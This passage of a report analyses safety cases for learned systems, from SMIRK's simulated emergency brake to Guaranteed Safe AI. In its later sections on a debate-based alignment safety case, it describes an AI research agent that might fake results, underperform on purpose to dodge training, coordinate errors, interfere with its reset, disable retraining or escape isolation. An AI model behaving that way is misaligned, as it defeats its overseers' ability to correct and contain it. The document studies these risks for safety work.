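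G2.3 covers only the part of the entailment from the model to the allocated requirement. AMLAS covers the rest, from the allocated requirement to the safety of the car, with an assumption, A1.1, that engineers have defined the allocated requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a full argument for this assumption in the safety case for the whole system, rather than in the component's. This division makes sense because the people who train a detector do not usually choose the car's brakes. But it also means that a team can complete every AMLAS document before anyone has shown that the car is safe.

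Other parts of D matter after deployment, when developers have to monitor the key assumptions and provide a response if one fails. For instance, a car whose detector works only in daylight could measure the light and hand control to a human driver at dusk. AMLAS also describes a car that compensates for errors in single images by taking the majority verdict over several. With five images and 80% accuracy on each, the majority is right about 94% of the time if the errors are independent, so D has to include that assumption.

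### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a commercial driving simulator. Borg and colleagues believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its developers.

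The car's radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision with the car, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if they differ too much. This anomaly detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car stops for something that is not a person. If the detection also passes a check against simple rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes at full power.

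The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The road is rural and straightforward, with clear markings, no other traffic and a speed limit of 70 kilometres per hour. The weather is clear and the sun is overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK as a system must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived two requirements for its pedestrian-recognition component from a workshop on hazards. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

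The "if" half of the system requirement follows from these by deduction, provided D includes the assumption that the radar reports every object on a collision course in time. The deduction does not extend to the next level down, where percentages replace "in all valid scenarios". Borg and colleagues adapted most of these figures from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings, and the 93% is the example figure given in AMLAS. They checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but did not calculate it from what braking requires. The safety case's evidence that the component requirements are valid is a formal inspection by reviewers from the project's participating organisations.

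The table gives the results on the verification images, which the developers had kept out of training.

| Requirement on the recogniser | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in 99% of sequences of five images, within 80 metres | 99.87% | 97.7% |

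Position errors also had to stay below 50 centimetres, and the recogniser had to process at least ten images per second. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. For the sequences of five images, this conclusion depends on the 3% limit on failed sequences used in their results tables, but the written requirement sets the limit at 1%. If the 1% limit is correct, neither version passes, because the network alone produces too many false positives and the version with the anomaly detector misses pedestrians in too many sequences.

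### The road worker

Within 80 metres of the car, the anomaly detector cut false positives from 330 to 23. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The published counts for men, women and children show that 2,546 of these were images of men. The verification images contain just three human figures (a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker), so all 2,546 show the road worker.

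Each figure went through the same set of scenarios, so the road worker should account for about a third of the images at that distance. If so, the recogniser missed him in 8 to 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most difficult group and showed that the recogniser met the limits for them, but did not check this for the road worker.

A likely explanation is that the training images contain only two men in business or casual clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes, and the anomaly detector is meant to reject anything that does not resemble them. One requirement is to recognise every pedestrian and the other is to reject unfamiliar false detections, but the component cannot tell an unfamiliar pedestrian, such as a road worker, from an unfamiliar false detection, such as a traffic cone. SMIRK did brake at once in the test scenarios with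 the road worker, so these misses may do no harm as long as they are not consecutive.

The number of images also makes the tests seem to cover more than they do. The verification set has 208,884 images, but an error rate measured on three people is weak evidence of the error rate for a fourth person.

### Braking on time and still hitting the pedestrian

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape such as a cone or a cube, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking as soon as the radar indicated an imminent collision, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

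These two collisions do not violate the system requirement, which is about when braking starts. Borg and colleagues explain that the car should stop if it can and otherwise slow down. But people want an emergency brake to keep the car from hitting anyone, or at least to make it hit them slowly. As with the automatic handbrake on a hill, a system can satisfy the written R and still fail at its purpose.

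In one of the collisions, a pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. If it had braked at 8 metres per second squared from the start, with the pedestrian running at 4 metres per second, it would have slowed to about 5 metres per second.

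The brakes can hardly have acted before the impact. The published timings do not explain why, because they measure the delay between the radar's first report and the start of braking, which was zero. That delay would be zero even if the radar reported late or the brakes responded slowly after the command. Both possibilities concern D, so improving the pedestrian network would not help.

### What the SMIRK case covers

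Borg and colleagues claim to have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its narrow operating conditions. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. They expect the requirements to carry over, and the data management and deployment stages to change the most.

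In the simulator, much of D is true because the developers wrote the scripts that way. A second pedestrian appears only if someone adds one, and the only objects that could cause ghost braking are five geometric shapes. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another, simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in another simulator.

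D also includes a human driver. When the anomaly detector rejects an image, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. Because the driver can brake, the hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. The argument therefore assumes that drivers keep watching the road even though the car usually brakes for them.

### Standards for hazards without a fault

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to combine it with standards for the whole system. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. But the aircraft's equipment at Warsaw worked as designed, and a car can likewise be dangerous without a malfunction if its designers overestimated what its sensors could perceive.

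ISO 21448 addresses this second kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Borg and colleagues worked from a draft of the standard, which ISO published in 2022. In their account, developers write requirements, identify risks and look for the conditions that would trigger each one, in the sense of Burton's causal model. They then verify that the system behaves acceptably in the hazardous scenarios they know about. They also search for scenarios they had not thought of, and estimate how likely the system is to encounter one they still haven't found. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the function or restrict its use.

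In terms of the formula, ISO 26262 mainly covers components that fail to meet S, while ISO 21448 also covers cases where every component meets S but R is still false. Searching for unknown scenarios means looking for false statements in D and gaps in the entailment. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks.

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. According to the engineering software company Ansys, which helped draft it, the first edition of 2020 focuses on whether the developer can demonstrate a strong safety case and does not prescribe particular engineering methods or technologies. Other bodies, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and ISO, have addressed learned components specifically. ISO's document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800.

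*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) summarises how a more general standard, ISO/IEC 15026, describes a single step in a safety case. The step derives a conclusion from premises in a stated context. Confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on whether the inference is valid, and a written justification has to support the inference. For the step from D and S to R, that justification is the satisfaction argument.

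### Must every step be a deduction?

Safety engineers disagree about how strong the justification has to be. In their framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take the strict view that every step from narrower claims to a broader one should eventually be deductive, meaning that the broader claim must be true if the narrower ones are. When it does not follow, whoever writes the case has to add a side-claim, an extra premise that closes the gap, and support it with its own evidence.

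SMIRK's percentages can illustrate this. Suppose R is that the car never hits a stationary pedestrian. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car that is four seconds from a collision is 78 metres away. It needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the recogniser processes ten images per second, it can miss the pedestrian in 27 images in a row and the car will still stop in time, assuming the brakes respond instantly. The side-claim is therefore that the recogniser never misses a pedestrian in more than 27 consecutive images.

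None of SMIRK's requirements states this, and it does not follow from the percentages that Borg and colleagues tested. The missing premise is arguably easier to satisfy than those percentages, and the researchers could check it on the image sequences they already have.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that deductive steps raise the standard of argument, because an author cannot rely on the reader to simply accept the connection between two claims. Jackson insisted on entailment for a similar reason, since nobody checks a fact that isn't written down. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case will be incomplete, and some of its steps inductive, while a system is still in development. A software tool can then insert a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", with no evidence attached, so the gap stays visible.

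The strict view also requires a search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the conclusion is false, from undercutting ones, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A recording in which SMIRK missed somebody in 30 consecutive images would rebut the side-claim. The verification images contain only three human figures, which undercuts the support for the side-claim because the recogniser may perform differently on other people. The aim is a belief that is indefeasible in practice, meaning that nobody can think of a credible doubt that would overturn it.

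Other engineers accept steps that make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, as long as the safety case states how confident its authors are. Their best argument is that deduction only moves uncertainty into the premises. For example, adding the premise "We have identified every relevant hazard" would make many weak steps deductively valid, but nobody can know that the premise is true. A regulator may learn more from an honest estimate that the conclusion is 90% likely than from a valid deduction that rests on such a premise.

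Numerical confidence in a claim can also change gradually. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. If a fleet's cars begin to brake slightly later than expected, numerical confidence can fall a little each week, whereas a purely qualitative case stays the same until someone decides that the claim is false.

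Confidence figures are hard to combine because the result depends on how the doubts are related, as it did for the underwater vehicle's monitors. If we are 95% confident in each of ten claims, our confidence in all ten together can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates their position. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour.

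The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Assurance 2.0 also separates deductive from inductive reasoning and treats the step from a piece of evidence to the claim it directly supports as inductive. For a learned component, much of the uncertainty lies in that step, because tests on some images have to support a claim about others. The two sides disagree about steps higher in the argument, such as the one from missed images to missed pedestrians. Physics and arithmetic can often make those steps deductive, and it seems reasonable to insist on this where they can. For a claim such as the completeness of a list of hazards, stating a degree of confidence is more honest than relying on a premise that nobody fully believes.

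### The temptation to confirm

Another objection to both kinds of safety case is that they are prone to confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, usually for an employer who wants to sell it, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Even honest and competent people can do this. A tidy diagram may make the problem worse, because readers who see evidence listed beneath a claim may not check whether it supports the claim.

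The SMIRK case contains two possible examples. The results tables use the looser of two limits, and the extra check on a difficult group covers children but not the road worker. There is no sign of bad faith. Borg and colleagues published the code, data and detailed results, and an outsider could not have noticed either problem without them.

Supporters of defeaters reply that searching for flaws can be part of making a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to general-purpose AI models, has the writers and reviewers of a case identify all potential defeaters and, for each one, construct an argument that could establish whether it is true. They must then refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Until they have done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its top claim is unsupported. If they cannot refute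 a serious defeater, the developers may have to modify the system or take it out of service.

This changes what counts as finished work but does not remove the incentive. No one can know that a list of defeaters is complete, and an author can fill it with easily refuted objections, which *Defeater Cards* calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. The paper proposes recording the reasons for raising each defeater, how serious it could be, the assumptions behind that assessment and, above all, the reasons for dismissing it. A reviewer can then examine those reasons as well as the doubts that remain. This works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the case's authors, which is easier for someone who does not depend on them.

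### The outside review of Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, a company that operates driverless trucks in the United States, hired an outside firm to review its safety case in 2026. Aurora first does its own assessments, in which staff compile evidence for each claim and the company then judges whether that evidence is sufficient. Every quarter, it presents the state of its safety cases to an internal safety review board, including assumptions, limitations and open findings. In slides, Aurora (2021) described the format as a mixture of GSN and prose, with a scope that covers the whole enterprise and not only the vehicle. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) also has this broad scope, covering cybersecurity and incident response as well as the driving system and its operational design domain.

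The outside reviewer was Edge Case, a Pittsburgh engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. In its announcement, Edge Case says it spent three months auditing the structure of the entire safety case but only a sample of the claims, which it selected itself. It compared Aurora's work with safety elements from NHTSA and with industry standards and guidance, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It concluded that the safety case is "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". It also says it confirmed that hard facts support Aurora's safety claims.

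The quoted conclusion is about the document and how Aurora manages it. A safety case can be well structured, follow the standards and be up to date while one of its assumptions about the road is false. The announcement also presents the result as a sign that the system is mature and ready for American highways, but it does not give the reasoning that connects the two.

Sampling also limits what the review can establish. The announcement does not state how many claims the safety case contains or how many Edge Case examined. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and 10 of them have inadequate evidence. A random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Reviewers can do better by choosing the claims that look weakest or matter most. But in a deductive argument, one false premise can leave the top claim unsupported, so a good average across the sample is only partly reassuring.

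Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case discloses this at the end of its announcement, Aurora lists the position on its website, and a trade press article, *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, mentions it. Edge Case says Urmson takes no part in selecting specific projects and does not review or influence the content of reports. Both companies describe the result as independent, even though Aurora paid for the review and its chief executive helps govern the firm that conducted it.

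The connection gives outsiders less reason to accept the conclusion on trust, and more reason to want the list of claims that Edge Case examined, the defeaters it considered and any problems it found. The announcement contains none of these. Still, the connection does not show that the conclusion is wrong. According to Ansys, people from Edge Case helped to write UL 4600, and few firms have the expertise to review a safety case of this kind, so such ties are hard to avoid.

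## End-to-end driving systems and general-purpose models

SMIRK's pedestrian recogniser could have its own requirements because it passed a definite output to the rest of the system. An end-to-end driving system is instead a single network, trained as a whole, that turns camera images into a driving plan, such as the car's path for the next few seconds. It has no separate pedestrian recogniser, and anything it computes about pedestrians may stay among its internal values, which have no agreed meaning.

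### From pixels to a driving plan

For an end-to-end driving network, S has to relate pixels to plans, because these are the network's only interface with the world. Engineers can specify, for instance, that a small change to the image barely changes the plan, but this is a robustness property and, as with a pedestrian detector, it cannot entail R. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) aims to verify end-to-end steering in conditions that nobody has driven in. Such a proof must cover a whole set of images, which somebody has to define. The set could be every image a renderer would produce as the car moves between two tested positions, but D must then again include the assumption that rendered images are realistic.

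The alternative is to write the specification S in terms of the road: in every situation the car meets, the plan keeps it from hitting anyone. This breaks Jackson and Zave's first rule, but S then entails the requirement R trivially, because it almost repeats R. All the difficulty is in showing that the network meets S, which is about as hard as showing that the car is safe.

A small part of the entailment still has to be proved because each plan covers only a few seconds. A plan could be free of collisions for three seconds and end with the car 5 metres behind a stopped lorry, still travelling at 15 metres per second. If the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop, so no later plan can prevent the collision. S therefore has to require that every plan ends in a state from which the car can still stop without a collision, and D has to include how closely the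 car follows its plans. This part can be proved mathematically, but the proof doesn't help with the images.

End-to-end networks are also harder to test on recorded drives. Testers can run a separate pedestrian detector on a recording and count consecutive misses. An end-to-end network's plan may differ from what the recorded driver did, and the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen if the car had followed that plan. Testers then need a simulator or many miles of driving on real roads.

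### Benchmarks, hazard analysis and guards

The published evidence for these systems is mostly empirical. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public papers offer better benchmark scores, training penalties for collisions or added emergency braking, and that formal verification is much less developed.

*DriveSafer* (2026) adds safety penalties during training and safety guidance when the network chooses a plan. On the NAVSIM benchmark, this reduced catastrophic failures, meaning scenes with a score of zero, by 48%. However, a count of benchmark scenes does not give a failure rate per mile. The researchers plan to test the method on a real vehicle.

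Others examine how developers made the network. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends an established hazard analysis method from vehicle operation to data collection, training, verification and deployment. In a case study of a motorway driving function, the method identified hazards such as badly designed scenes and biases in combining sensor data, and traced them to causes such as poor data or the training objective. Developers can address these causes, but doing so does not establish that the network meets S. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers the safety argument itself, for driving models that combine vision, language and action. A pattern can supply the structure of a safety case, but developers still have to obtain the evidence that supports it.

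Another approach is to leave the network alone and restrict its commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that works in three stages:

1. It reads the information about the scene that the network already exposes.
2. It applies explicit traffic-safety rules, each derived from an established model of safety or vehicle dynamics.
3. It limits the throttle, brake or steering to what the rules allow.

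The guard needs no training, and the paper reports a 15% rise in task success. The guard also gives the safety argument a component that engineers can specify, because its rules relate definite inputs to definite limits. But R follows only if D includes the assumption that the exposed information is accurate. Suppose the network outputs a distance of 30 metres to the vehicle ahead when the true distance is 14, and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second. A rule based on the 15-metre stopping distance will let the car continue although it can no longer stop in time. The guard also gets its information from the network it is supposed to protect against, so one misread image can make both the plan and the check wrong.

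### Putting an interface back

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), an agenda, proposes designing systems so that the specification S has something to refer to. Foundation models are large networks, such as language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the agenda, they help interpret sensor data but do not control the vehicle directly. Their output goes into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, positions, relations and constraints. The system plans from this record instead of the network's internal values.

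Besides a file format, the interface between the neural and symbolic parts has to specify the vocabulary of objects, the coordinates and units, the period for which a statement is valid, and how the network reports uncertainty. A perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also give the supporting evidence, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions under which the answer is likely to be reliable. It should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing this down as an assume-guarantee contract, but point out that a written contract does not guarantee anything by itself.

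During operation, a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when a safety condition fails. Engineers prove properties of the monitor's logic but choose its thresholds by testing.

Foundation models can also help write the specifications, as long as other tools check the results. One system in the agenda, TARGET, uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language, then checks the translation against the rules of that language before generating simulator scenarios. Another, SAFE, builds scenarios from accident reports and road sketches.

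This design's advantage over a guard on an end-to-end network is that evidence about the symbolic record is also evidence about the plan, because the planner works from that record. An end-to-end network may expose correct information while its plan depends on something else. However, the symbolic planner can use only what the record's vocabulary can express. If the vocabulary has no term for a pedestrian looking at a phone, the car cannot slow down for that reason, whereas an end-to-end network might have learned to.

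The interface also does not resolve the difficulty with specification by data, because someone still has to show that the symbol "pedestrian" appears when a pedestrian is present. Zheng and colleagues accept that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A general-purpose model, such as a language model that answers questions and writes software, has no fixed task from which to derive S. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety argument on the effects of the model's outputs instead. The three components of its framework correspond closely to the formula. Its "safety specification" is R in this report's terminology, because it describes acceptable effects on the world.

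| Component | Place in the argument | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | D | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a model formally verified against the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | R | the intuitions of human judges | a formal statement of everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | shows that D and the AI system's behaviour entail R | improvised tests | a proof short enough for people to read and check |

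The verifier may examine the AI system itself or each of its outputs. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, favours a "gatekeeper" for outputs. The AI system must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the safety criteria, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before the action can affect the world. S is then the claim that the gatekeeper releases no action without a valid proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be a small program even if the AI system is enormous.

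For an end-to-end car, a gatekeeper would check each plan without needing to analyse the network. But the proof would have to start from the present positions of the car and everyone near it, which still come from sensors and perception software. Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example includes models of the other components, road users and weather, and a ranked set of driving rules. A backup system has to satisfy a smaller set of rules under weaker assumptions, and monitors check during operation whether the assumptions hold.

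### Can anyone write a good enough D?

The most common objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

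(1 − ε)ⁿ

The bound can be weak. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step and ten steps a second, it falls to about 37% after 100 seconds.

They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write D down, but an explicit and true D may still be too weak to entail R. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. But an AI system needs to predict only the course of events it is trying to bring about, while a safety proof has to cover every course that D allows.

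Nora Ammann, who worked on the paper, answers that a model need not be exact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do and possibly more (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). For example, a model can correctly state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, as a set of possible behaviours, each of which the proof must cover.

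A cautious model of the environment may include too many possible behaviours. Suppose it allows any pedestrian to run in any direction at 3 metres per second. A person standing 1 metre from a car's path could then be in front of it in a third of a second. Even if the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared without delay, it can stop in that time only from 9 kilometres per hour or less. To be proved safe under this model, it would have to crawl past everyone on the pavement. Justifying normal speeds requires assuming that people seldom step out without warning, which can be false.

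A commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and useful. The same commenter thinks a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless, but this seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on D and a monitor can detect when D fails. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology soundly enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. If the model allows every response a person might have to a message, hardly any message will be provably harmless.

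In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Max Tegmark had never proposed a program to decide which DNA sequences are safe in their earlier work. Instead, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop synthesis machines from making anything else.

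This makes the proof feasible by putting the biology into D, as the assumption that every sequence on the list is safe. It also excludes useful sequences that nobody has listed yet. It does not fully answer the objection to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because that paper includes a more ambitious example, in which a "bioengineering agent" uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a given sequence's risk is below a limit.

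Hatfield-Dodds also argues that developing verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Omohundro thinks an AI system that accepts only formal problems, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve anything people want solved equally well. That depends on what share of valuable work people can state formally, and a commenter asks for an estimate.

### The programme in 2026

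The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. It originally planned to fund a team to train specialised AI systems for the work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA abandoned this plan because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He had already considered it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

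Ammann has since become programme director and Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) moves £18 million from training models to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also drops the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, because Ammann now judges timely international agreement less likely. The programme instead concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in 2027. ARIA opened another call for projects on 4 September 2026.

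Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because D can be short. A firewall's requirement, for instance, mainly concerns which data it lets through, so R is close to S, and D consists largely of statements about how the hardware works. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. HACMS, an earlier American military programme, had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including attacks on a helicopter.

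Ammann acknowledges that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Success with firewalls would be evidence that AI can make proofs easy to produce, but not that anyone can write a D for human behaviour or biology.

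### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue from how developers train a model instead of from a formal model of the world. They imagine an AI research agent, somewhat more capable than people, that works inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages research, for example by faking results. Their argument fits the formula as follows:

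- R: the agent causes no unacceptable outcome.
- S: at most a fraction ε of its answers and actions are wrong.
- D: the agent works under restrictions that make a small number of errors harmless.

In Buhl and colleagues' argument, S is the claim that the agent is mostly honest, and they define honesty as giving correct answers. Developers cannot simply test S, because the agent's work may be too difficult for people to judge.

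One proposal is to train an agent through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a claim simple enough for a simulated human to judge, and the result determines the reward. This is meant to make honest answers earn the most reward at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

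To argue that such answers are correct, the sketch compares them with an imaginary procedure that examines every argument and counterargument and consults a judge about each. This would take far too long to run. The claims are that it would give mostly correct answers and that debate reaches nearly the same answers at much lower cost. Several premises behind these claims remain unproven:

| Premise | Support so far |
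|---|---|
| The model does not avoid good strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them | Ideas for methods; Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap |
| Training reaches the right equilibrium | A mathematical result about simpler games |
| A debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A new form of debate that may prevent this |
| Small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer | None yet |
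| Human judges have little systematic bias on the questions they decide | Proposals for trial debates and comparisons with known answers |

The premise about small errors matters less for safety than the others, because in this form of debate the system gives no answer when that premise fails. Human bias is more serious because random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but a consistent bias would teach the agent to give answers that people wrongly believe.

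### From mostly honest to safe

The remaining premises concern deployment. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes repeated debates about whether it is true. They also keep training the agent on its current work, because its behaviour could otherwise change in new situations. A separate copy that talks to researchers needs its own safety argument.

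Buhl and colleagues call such a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks tenfold when T grows a hundredfold.

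The step from S to R then holds only if sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, sabotage takes at least 50 bad ones, and ε is 0.1%. If ε limits each run separately, the agent can take at most 10 bad actions per run and the argument works. But if ε is an average over many runs, the agent could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others.

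If errors were independent, such a concentration would be extremely unlikely, but Buhl and colleagues cannot assume independence because they allow for an agent that deliberately coordinates its errors. Their proposed calculation uses the expected number of bad actions, but a finished safety case would have to show that the limit holds within each run.

They do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. The argument is also not designed to hold in high-stakes settings, where one bad action may cause serious harm before the model can be retrained. The sketch is still useful because it identifies the missing evidence, and because a company could make some of the sketch's premises about deployment true by building the data centre to satisfy them.

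*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment in general depart from established practice because they justify a system after development, whereas a safety case should guide the treatment of hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train and deploy the agent. But the sketch covers only one of its three dangers in detail, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape to be addressed by similar arguments.

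### Where the system ends

In November 2026, Austin Long argued that the system boundary, the environment and harm are hard to define for highly capable systems. The formula depends on all three definitions, because S applies to what is inside the boundary, D applies to what is outside it, and R has to exclude harm.

Engineers can define a lift controller's boundary by listing its wires. A general-purpose model's boundary is less clear because the model may use other programs, run as many copies and leave notes for later runs. Buhl and colleagues draw a boundary by isolating and resetting the data centre, but they note that this could fail, for example if the model interferes with the reset or if separate copies coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

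A capable agent might change the conditions that the safety argument assumes about the environment (D), for example by disabling its own retraining, whereas a lift controller cannot change the relation between its motor and the lift car. D can also be false from the start. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations, contrary to the assumption that the test environment was isolated.

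*Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* treats language models as agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its author supports research on safety guardrails but doubts that strong assurances are possible for a system that wasn't designed to be verifiable, or that such assurances would arrive in time.

All three definitions are easier when the system is isolated and its task is narrow, which is why Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to AI research and exclude questions involving value judgements. For a chatbot that advises the public, harm may depend on who reads the advice and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a measurable substitute for harm can sometimes serve as R. But they warn that a substitute that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so when a powerful system optimises for it, in which case the system could satisfy R and still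 hurt people.
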